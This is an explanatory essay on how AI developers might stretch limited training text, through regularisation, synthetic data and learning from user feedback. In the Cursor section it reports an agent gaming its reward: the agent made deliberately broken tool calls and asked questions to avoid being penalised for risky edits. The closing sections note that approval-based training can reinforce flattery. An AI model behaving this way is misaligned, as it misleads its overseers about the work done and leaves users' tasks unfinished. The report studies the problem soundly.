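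Much of the diffusion models' advantage seems to come from the variety of prediction tasks they train on. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained ordinary models on 16 different orderings of each passage, their loss came close to that of the diffusion models.

However, all of these models used the usual weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a lower loss than the ordinary model, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are roughly equal, and most of diffusion's earlier advantage had come from comparing it with badly regularised models.

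Hiding tokens is still useful. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token in both clean passages and copies with some tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

Diffusion also needs enormous amounts of compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion overtakes ordinary training grows as the number of unique tokens to the power 2.174. Extended to 10 trillion tokens, their formula gives 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 7,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. This is a very long extrapolation, but better regularisation of the ordinary models would raise the crossover point further. Diffusion looks more promising for small specialised collections than for the whole web.

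Diffusion is a new training objective, not a new architecture in the sense used here. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same transformer for both kinds of model, with no added parts. They changed what the network predicts and let each position draw on later positions as well as earlier ones.

### How much time this buys

If the amount of text that developers need doubles every year, a technique that cuts that amount by a factor of s delays the date they run out by log₂ s years. The 5.17-fold reduction would delay it by about 2.4 years. The standard recipe in these comparisons already repeats its text, so the gain comes on top of ordinary repetition. It would move Epoch AI's median date from 2028 to about 2030.

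| Method | Saving in text | Years gained | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09× | 1.1 | Trained |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 2.29× | 1.2 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of five such models | 3.75× | 1.9 | Trained |
| Ensemble of unlimited number and size | 5.17× | 2.4 | Extrapolated |

The first problem with this calculation is compute. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model trained on a single pass through 200 million tokens should have 10 million parameters, and training it takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If each network made 16 passes, as Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles prescribes, their best ensemble would have taken roughly 11,000 times as much compute. Muennighoff and colleagues needed about 7,000 times the compute of a one-pass run to reach their lowest loss when training on 100 million tokens.

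Developers won't have that much spare compute in time. If they are already making two to five passes when the text runs short, they are using 4 to 25 times the compute of the ideal one-pass run. With compute growing fourfold a year, they would be using about 100 to 700 times as much as that run after 2.4 years. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments with 250 million tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 started to beat the usual setting at about 170 times. So strong regularisation might just be starting to help by then, while large ensembles would still need far too much compute. A gain of about a year seems more realistic than one of 2.4 years.

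The experiments also used very little text. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion unique tokens, and even the low estimate of the world's good text is 30,000 times that. They found savings of about fivefold at all four amounts of text they tried, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving stays constant as text increases. But curves that agree on small experiments can differ greatly at larger scales. For an infinitely large model trained on 15 trillion tokens, SoftQ gives a loss of about 1.0, while Kim and colleagues' curves, fitted to text from the same collection, never fall below about 1.9. The finding that four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text comes from much larger runs, so it deserves more confidence.

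It's also unclear how much these lower losses improve what a model can do. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes before looking at any test scores, which makes their results more credible. Their best ensemble did 9% better than their best unregularised model on three tests of basic science and everyday physical reasoning, but these were easy tests, chosen because models this small fail harder ones. Xu and colleagues report that their score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing gets 50%.

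The mathematics experiment is better evidence, because it started from a capable model. The ensemble solved 53% of a set of school word problems, up from 28% before the extra training, and 23.5% of a set of competition problems, up from 7%. But the model trained on all 73 billion tokens scored almost as well on both, at 49.5% and 23.4%. The techniques made up for missing text, but these results show no ability that more text wouldn't also have produced.

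## Training on text written by models

A model trained many times on the same page starts to memorise its wording. To avoid this, developers can have a model reword the page between passes or write new text.

### How developers make synthetic text

Rewriting starts from an existing document. *Kimi K2* cuts long documents into short excerpts and has a model rewrite them in order, with the surrounding text as context and a prompt asking for a particular style or point of view. It then joins the pieces and checks that the new version means the same as the original. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), a lecture by Tramel, a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, gives an example. The original sentence puts California's electricity generation in 2019 at about 285 terawatt-hours, nearly one-fifth of it solar. The rewrite gives the same facts in new words, with the state's grid producing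 roughly 285 terawatt-hours and solar supplying close to 20%.

Developers can also have a model write about a topic from memory. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters write textbook chapters, often with exercises, about random keywords from web pages. Text like this can be repetitive and wrong. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, describes asking Claude for short stories about a historic event and getting three out of four about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Giving the model a Wikipedia article to work from makes the text more accurate and the topics more varied.

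For code and mathematics, developers can generate answers and keep only the correct ones. A model writes a problem and some attempts at solving it, and a program tests the attempts. Those that pass join the training set, and the new model trains on them as it would on any other text. One of Tramel's examples is translating a Python function into C++ and running the result to check it. Microsoft's developers reversed the process for Phi-4 by having a model write problems to fit existing code and keeping the pairs that matched.

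### Model collapse

The best-known worry about synthetic text comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Rare cases disappeared first, and the output grew increasingly uniform.

Rare facts can disappear when each model trains on text written by the previous one. Suppose a fact appears in one passage in a million, each generation writes a million passages, and each model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training text. The chance that the first synthetic set omits the fact is about 37%, and once it is missing, no later generation can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. A fact that appears in one passage in a thousand is almost certain to survive over the same period.

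In this experiment, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, which developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the models didn't collapse if the real data stayed in the training set and synthetic data accumulated alongside it.

The effect is easiest to see with a "model" that learns only an average. The first generation estimates the average from T real measurements, each with variance σ², so the variance of its error is σ²/T. It then generates T new values for the next generation. If these replace the real ones, every generation adds another error of the same size, and after n generations the variance is:

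n × σ²/T

If everything stays in the set, generation n's new values make up only 1/n of it. Their error shifts the average by only 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² as much variance. The total is:

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²/T

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65. After a hundred generations, the variance is 100 times the original under replacement and 1.63 times the original under accumulation, even though real data is by then only 1% of the accumulated set. Keeping the real data prevents a collapse, but the synthetic data in this example never improves the model, and the first of the hundred models is still the best.

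Developers also collect synthetic text by accident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. This makes new web pages less useful as a source of human writing. But archives such as Common Crawl still hold the old pages, so synthetic text seems to be adding to human writing much more than replacing it.

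Kang and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which making 1% of the training text synthetic was enough to cause harm. In their own, much larger experiments, they found no such harm from rewritten text. Text from synthetic textbooks did worse, which they consider consistent with model collapse. That interpretation seems doubtful, because they trained only one generation of models, and a model trained only on textbooks will predict other kinds of writing badly whether people or models wrote the textbooks.

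### What the large tests found

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger training budgets, models trained on one-third web text rewritten by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no better than training only on ordinary web text. Training only on model-written textbooks was clearly worse, though a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook ordinary web text after about 20 billion tokens. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%.

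The five- to tenfold figure probably overstates what a large developer would gain, because the comparison used unfiltered web text. Developers normally discard most web text, and some of the benefit of rewriting may come simply from cleaner prose. Synthetic text also seemed less useful as the models got bigger.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a similar speed-up, though DatologyAI, which produced the paper, sells data curation and has a commercial interest in the result. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of its mixture matched the test scores of one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. Compared with a strong earlier collection of synthetic text, the speed-up was 2.7-fold.

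DatologyAI's researchers also tested whether synthetic text can make up for missing human text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on 14 tests:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of good web text, read once | 46.2% |
| Half good web text, half model-written continuations of it | 46.2% |
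| Half good web text, half summaries | 46.7% |
| Half good web text, half synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories | 47.1% |
| Half good web text, half rewritten poor web text | 48.6% |
| Half good web text, half rewritten versions of the same text | 49.2% |
| The full BeyondWeb method | 50.4% |

Training on 10 billion tokens of real text plus rewritten versions of it produced scores three points higher than training on 20 billion tokens of real text. Style may explain part of this gain, since the tests consist of questions and the researchers found that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational. Adding more natural conversation to the training text raised scores modestly, but they soon levelled off.

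Using several different rewrites of the same text also helps. The Kimi team trained an early version of K2 on Wikipedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8%, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different versions gave 28.9%. Most of the gain came from the first rewriting. In the actual training run, the team rewrote each collection at most twice, and they list factual errors and the difficulty of covering more subjects as unsolved problems.

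Rewording probably helps in part because models need to be trained on a fact many times to learn it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found experimentally that models reached their full capacity of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact. Rewriting supplies more exposures without repeating the exact words. It can even help with rare facts, which model collapse destroys first. Tramel cites a 2025 experiment in which a model generated timelines, concept maps and memory aids from source documents. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them matched Llama 3.1 405B, a model fifty times its size, at recalling obscure facts.

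Synthetic problems and answers have also improved models' performance in mathematics. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SynthLLM, which selects mathematical web pages and has models write and answer questions based on them. Some questions come from a single page and others combine concepts from several. After further training on 4.5 billion tokens of this material, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 71.3% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and one with 3 billion solved 60.0%.

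Qin and colleagues also predict that the gains will start to level off at about 300 billion tokens, 67 times as much text as they tried. This forecast is hard to take literally because their curves show the smaller model overtaking the larger one, with 84.4% against 83.2% at 4 trillion tokens.

### The AI Index verdict and what developers do

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that there is "still no definitive evidence" that synthetic data can fully offset a shortage of real data in pretraining. According to its report, mixing synthetic and real data can speed up training five- to tenfold, but doesn't lead to better final performance than real data. The institute also finds that training only on synthetic data has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks. The French company Pleias, for example, has trained two small general-purpose models, Monad and Baguettotron,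 on synthetic text.

The verdict seems right, but two of the details behind it don't match the research. Kang and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that every mixture they tried would eventually reach a *lower* loss than unfiltered web text alone. The SynthLLM models are Llama models that Meta had already pretrained in the ordinary way. Only their additional mathematics training was synthetic, so the report's description of them as "trained entirely on synthetic data" is inaccurate.

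Developers have been using more and more synthetic text. According to Tramel, Phi-4 trained on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, about 40% of its data, and 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's public Nemotron-CC collection are synthetic. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose 8.2 trillion training tokens include text generated by the developer's own models and by stronger open models.

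*K2-Horizon* reports using roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, the largest disclosed amount. They include mathematical solutions, reasoning about code, planning exercises and games as well as rewritten text. If all of them are in the 22-trillion-token corpus that four of the models share, they make up about 45% of it, more than the 30% that Kang and colleagues found best for rewritten web pages. The largest K2-Horizon model came first or second among five comparable open models on most tests of coding and tool use, and did worst on expert-level science. But the four models that share a corpus were all trained on the same synthetic text, so comparing them doesn't show how much it helped.

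This practice is consistent with the Stanford report's verdict. Developers add synthetic text to trillions of tokens of human text, while the verdict is about whether synthetic text could make up for missing human text.

Neither compute nor money is much of an obstacle to generating synthetic text. Tramel calculates that producing the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC with a 12-billion-parameter generator would take 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole collection. He estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens on NVIDIA H100 chips. At that price, 10 trillion tokens would cost $140,000 to $350,000.

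Small models also seem good enough for rewriting. Kang and colleagues got better training text from an 8-billion-parameter model than from a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. *BeyondWeb* reports only marginal gains from models larger than 3 billion parameters.

### Whether a model can teach what it doesn't know

A common objection is that a model can't put anything into a text that it didn't get from its own training. Information theory has an exact version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the facts about the world, Y the human text that the generator trained on, and Z the text that it writes. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then:

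I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof splits up the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Let X be the world, Y the human text and Z the synthetic text. I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for a reader who already has Y. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y, so a reader who has all the human text learns nothing more about the world from the synthetic text. The chain rule gives I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y). Since I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

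Text that a model derives from human writing adds no information for an ideal reader, who could already work out everything the human writing implies. The number 2,021 determines its prime factors, for example, but writing "43 × 47" next to it still helps anyone who finds factorising hard. Neural networks are far from ideal readers, because they do a limited amount of calculation for each token and learn only part of what a passage contains. A text that spells out a conclusion, or connects two documents that nobody had connected, can teach a model something it would otherwise have missed.

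The clearest evidence for this is Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment, in which a student model outperformed a teacher of the same size, even though the same 200 million tokens were the only human text used to train either model.

The theorem also stops applying when something else connects the synthetic text to the world, such as a search result, a laboratory measurement or a test written by a programmer. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a certain kind of problem. With ten independent attempts per problem, it will solve about 89% of the problems at least once. If a reliable test picks out the correct attempts, the new training set contains no wrong answers, even though 80% of the model's attempts were wrong. Learning that a particular attempt passed provides log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3, bits of information that the model couldn't have supplied by itself.

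A proof checker only applies fixed rules. Strictly speaking, it adds computation and no information about the world, but it separates good proofs from bad ones just as usefully. Most subjects have no such checker. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that scientific papers omit most of the failed experiments and discussion behind a result, and that checking a new claim often requires an experiment.

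A generator can also pass on knowledge from text that the new model hasn't trained on, which makes most of the results above hard to interpret. DatologyAI's researchers acknowledge this problem in their continuation test, where the generator, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on far more than the experiment's 20 billion tokens. Their rewriting tests have the same problem. A smaller generator doesn't remove it, because even small models have usually trained on trillions of tokens.

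A leading developer that has already trained on nearly all the good text has no model trained on more of it to learn from. Its gains have to come from extra computation and outside checks, and nobody has published a large test that isolates their effect. If rewriting doubled the value of the developer's text, as the small DatologyAI test suggests it might, Epoch AI's date would be a year later. Part of that year would overlap with the gain from stronger regularisation, since both techniques get more out of the same text.

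## How feedback from users becomes training

A model's users are one outside source of new information for it. They point out mistakes, paste in error messages, and keep or delete the code it writes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Developers can train on these messages as additional text, or use them as evidence about which answers were good.

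### What users reveal

Most of the evidence is a by-product of ordinary use:

| Signal | What it reveals | Why it is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether this person liked the answer | It gives no reason, and people who rate answers may not be typical |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer to the same request is better | Tastes differ, and many pairs are nearly equal |
| Repeated or rephrased request | The first answer probably missed the point | The user may have changed their mind |
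| Correction in words | What was wrong, and often what the user wanted | The correction may be mistaken or mixed with a new request |
| Code accepted, kept or deleted | Whether the code was good enough to use | People accept code without checking it, and delete code for unrelated reasons |
| Outcome of a whole task | Whether the work succeeded | It arrives late, and other things affect it |

Satisfied users rarely say so. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise. Another 26.5% retried a request with added detail or feedback, and 4.8% repeated a request with nothing new. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

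Chatterji and colleagues also had a model judge satisfaction from people's next messages, and counted more than four good interactions for every bad one by July 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the WildChat figures. The users and models were different, but the definitions probably matter too, since a request for a shorter version could be a complaint or just the next step in the work. The ratio was over seven to one for small talk, personal reflection and role play, but only 2.7 to one for technical help. A developer who rewarded satisfaction without adjusting for topic would partly be rewarding small talk. Comparing two answers to the same request avoids this problem.

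### Comparisons, reward models and RLHF

The classic method of training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score, r. The scores predict people's choices through this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If one answer scores one point higher, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

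The training program fits the reward model by minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The adjustments therefore come mostly from pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) the new one, training maximises the average of:

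r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r(y)/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.5 and one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 7.4 times as large.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shortcut from 2023, removes the separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given request. The constant cancels in the preference formula:

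P(a preferred to b) = σ(β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π₀(b)))

Developers can then fit the language model to the comparisons directly.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made RLHF standard in 2022. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Even so, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly held no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was much better at doing what people asked.

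Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, but paid contractors judged the answers. Their work is expensive, and the amount of judging grows with the budget, not with the number of users.

### Learning from ordinary conversations

Three recent methods try to use follow-up messages instead.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested two versions of their method on Llama 3.1 8B. Both begin by summarising each user's past conversations into a short profile, which might record a preference for numbers and evidence. In the first version, the model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them using the profile. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best answer to the worst.

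The researchers held back later conversations from 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's originals. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with rewrites and to 51.3% with profile-based scores. But having the model write new answers without seeing the follow-ups raised it to 46.3%, so the users' feedback accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained from rewrites. In a small test, ten people preferred each trained model to the original more than 70% of the time.

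The raw feedback was noisy, so the researchers filtered out bad requests and rewrites that scored worse than the original. In a test on users' conversations, the method gained 23.4 points with the filters and only 2.5 without them. The users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers replaced these with Llama's to avoid training on GPT output, so some complaints may not have fitted the new answers.

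Jin and colleagues also report a rise from 26.5% to 31.8% on four reasoning tests, but the users in that experiment were simulated. The simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, based on annotations by people who had checked each step more carefully than most ordinary users would.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer. They show the model the user's next message as a hint and recalculate the probability of each token in its earlier answer. The update for each token depends on:

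A = ln P(token with the hint) − ln P(token without the hint)

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive A and lowers it for those with a negative A. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for only a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Suppose that seeing the complaint cuts the model's probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.06. Then A is ln(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to continue in similar cases. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, so A is close to zero and training hardly changes the model.

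Researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat chosen for signs of feedback. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. On hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, it rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. Training on a random sample of WildChat instead lowered that last score from 14.0% to 13.4%.

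The useful information was in the users' reactions. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older models had written many of those answers, and more than half of the conversations contained some sign of dissatisfaction.

A user's follow-up can also mix a correction with personal taste and an unrelated request. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have the model split the follow-up and classify each part. If a user corrects a fact, every good answer to the original request should include the correction. A request for a cooking analogy is a refinement that suits only some answers. A request for a poem on another subject provides no information about the first answer.

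They freeze the original parameters and train two small sets of extra ones. The first learns the corrections, using Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, and changes the model's normal behaviour. The second learns when to make an optional refinement and when to leave the answer alone. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts of real follow-ups as corrections, 43% as refinements and 38% as neither, so only the 19% justified a change for everyone.

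After training on 15,000 real examples, Mistral's Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval and none on MMLU-Pro. Simulated feedback worked better for Qwen3-8B, whose average score on the researchers' main test rose from 49.2 to 55.9. But a newer Qwen model simulated the users, so some of the gain may have come from learning from a better model. Li and colleagues judged the feedback fully usable in 97% of the simulated tasks and only 50% of the real ones.

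All three groups ran AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers with reference answers and corrects for length:

| Training on real users' conversations | Model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites guided by follow-ups | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 35.2% |
| New answers written without follow-ups | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Reward model with user profiles | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 77.9% |
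| Reward model without user profiles | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 77.0% |
| Self-distillation, filtered conversations | Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 51.9% |
| Self-distillation, random conversations | Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Selective updating | Ministral3-14B | 63.8% | 66.4% |

The reward model achieved nearly all of the 77.9% without any information about the individual users. Users added between half a point and about 2.6 points. Personal taste is much easier to learn. When Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who wanted short, casual answers, the updated model beat the original over 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges.

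### Cursor's online training

The experiments with real users' conversations relied on old logs, so the models never got real people's reactions to their own new answers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

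Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is worth making only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This kind of reinforcement learning needs users' reactions to the current version, so Cursor releases each new version to users before calculating the next update. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

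The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That saves programmers a lot of distraction, but it isn't evidence that the model could write better code.

Cursor now does something similar with Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how, in each round, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the model's parameters and tests the result for regressions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response time fell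 by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error.

The agent also found ways around the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't be penalised. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the training rules. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than in a simulated test. That seems right when users can see that the work hasn't been done, but they are worse at noticing flattery or a plausible error.

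### What the data terms allow

OpenAI's terms let it train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on data from business accounts or from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

Anthropic was more restrictive until August 2025, when it began asking people with Free, Pro and Max accounts whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. If they agree, it can keep the data for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. The change didn't apply to its commercial customers.

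By default, developers therefore often can't use the conversations most likely to contain specialist work. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of ChatGPT messages on personal accounts in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work.

### A year of messages, in tokens and in bits

Eighteen billion messages a week is 936 billion a year. If users write 100 tokens per message, that makes about 94 trillion tokens, which is within Epoch AI's range of 50 to 200 trillion for all the good public text. The 100 is an assumption, but a reasonable one given that in WildChat, opening requests average 725 characters (roughly 160 tokens) and follow-ups with feedback average 272 characters (roughly 60 tokens).

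The total is probably higher now. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had nearly 1 billion weekly users, up from 700 million a year earlier. If each user still sent 26 messages a week, they would write about 134 trillion tokens a year. Individual use may also have grown, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

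Most of this text wouldn't be much use for pretraining. Millions of people ask the same things. About two-thirds of requests for help with writing ask ChatGPT to change text the user has supplied, which may come from the web or from a chatbot. Here is a rough set of discounts, starting from the 2025 figure:

| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| All user-written text in a year | 94 trillion |
| Remove 20% for opt-outs and deleted chats | 75 trillion |
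| Keep 10% to 40%, as Epoch AI does for web pages | 7.5 to 30 trillion |
| Remove half as repetition of other chats or known text | 4 to 15 trillion |

The 20% and the half are guesses. If they are about right, a year of chats would be worth 8 to 75 trillion tokens after allowing for two to five passes. Adding those to Epoch AI's 300 trillion would delay the shortage by two weeks to four months, and only for OpenAI, since other developers don't have these conversations.

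Users' messages contain far more information than their ratings do. A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit, when both are equally likely. With four good ratings for every bad one, it carries 0.72 bits. Even if users rated every answer, a year of ratings would come to at most 936 billion bits, or 117 gigabytes. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token needs about 2.9 bits to encode each token, so a message of 100 tokens contains about 290 bits.

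Most of those bits are about the user's subject and choice of words, not the quality of the previous answer. But a user who writes that a program crashes on an empty list has identified the fault, which a thumbs down wouldn't do. If 3% of ChatGPT's messages contained feedback that good, OpenAI would get 28 billion useful messages a year. The self-distillation experiment used about 50,000 exchanges, so it is little guide to the effect of training on half a million times as many.

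### Whether more users give a compounding lead

Some people expect a feedback loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose feedback improves the model further. This loop can give a company a growing lead only if more feedback keeps improving the model substantially, even when the company already has a lot of it.

Statistical noise works against that, because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose half of an agent's edits survive in users' code, and a new version raises that share to 51.14%, a relative gain of 2.28%. By a standard rule, comparing the two versions takes about 16 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.0114² observations of each, or about 31,000. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many. For a company with a tenth of the users, the smallest detectable improvement is about three times as large, but a popular product passes these thresholds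 quickly. Training needs far more data than a comparison, and Jackson and colleagues say that their signal is noisy enough to require large batches, but the returns to extra data still diminish.

More varied users help in small experiments. Jin and colleagues got better results from conversations with 1,268 users than from the same amount of conversation with ten. That supports having a broad user base, but it doesn't show that a billion users are better than a hundred million.

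Cursor's choices also suggest that user data isn't enough. The company has plenty of programmers to learn from, yet *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open pretrained model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor also relied heavily on synthetic tasks, and says it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many of them as Composer 2.

ChatGPT's popularity hasn't shut out its rivals either. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that it had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. A year or so later, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* listed both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the leading models for software engineering. But the two companies may have differed much less in useful feedback than in visitors. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but 33% of work-related Claude conversations, so both companies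 could have been seeing similar amounts of programming.

The advantage may therefore depend more on what people do with a model than on how many people use it. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would be judging finished work. A company with many such users would learn which jobs its agents can complete, which a rival couldn't learn from the public web.

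## Where training on user approval goes wrong

The methods in the last section all treat approval as evidence that an answer was good, which it usually is. But training reinforces anything that earns approval, including flattery and convincing mistakes, so more feedback doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

### Pushing too hard on a reward model

A reward model overrates some bad answers. A language model trained to score highly on it will drift towards those answers, and past some point the actual quality of its answers falls while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

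Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Using people would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they trained a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large one's scores, which rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve:

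R = d(α − β log d)

R is the true quality, measured as the large model's average score, with the original language model's score set to zero. The distance d measures how far training has moved the language model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. The penalty in RLHF also uses this divergence. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain.

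The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, so quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd. Here is an example with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.57 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 (the peak) |
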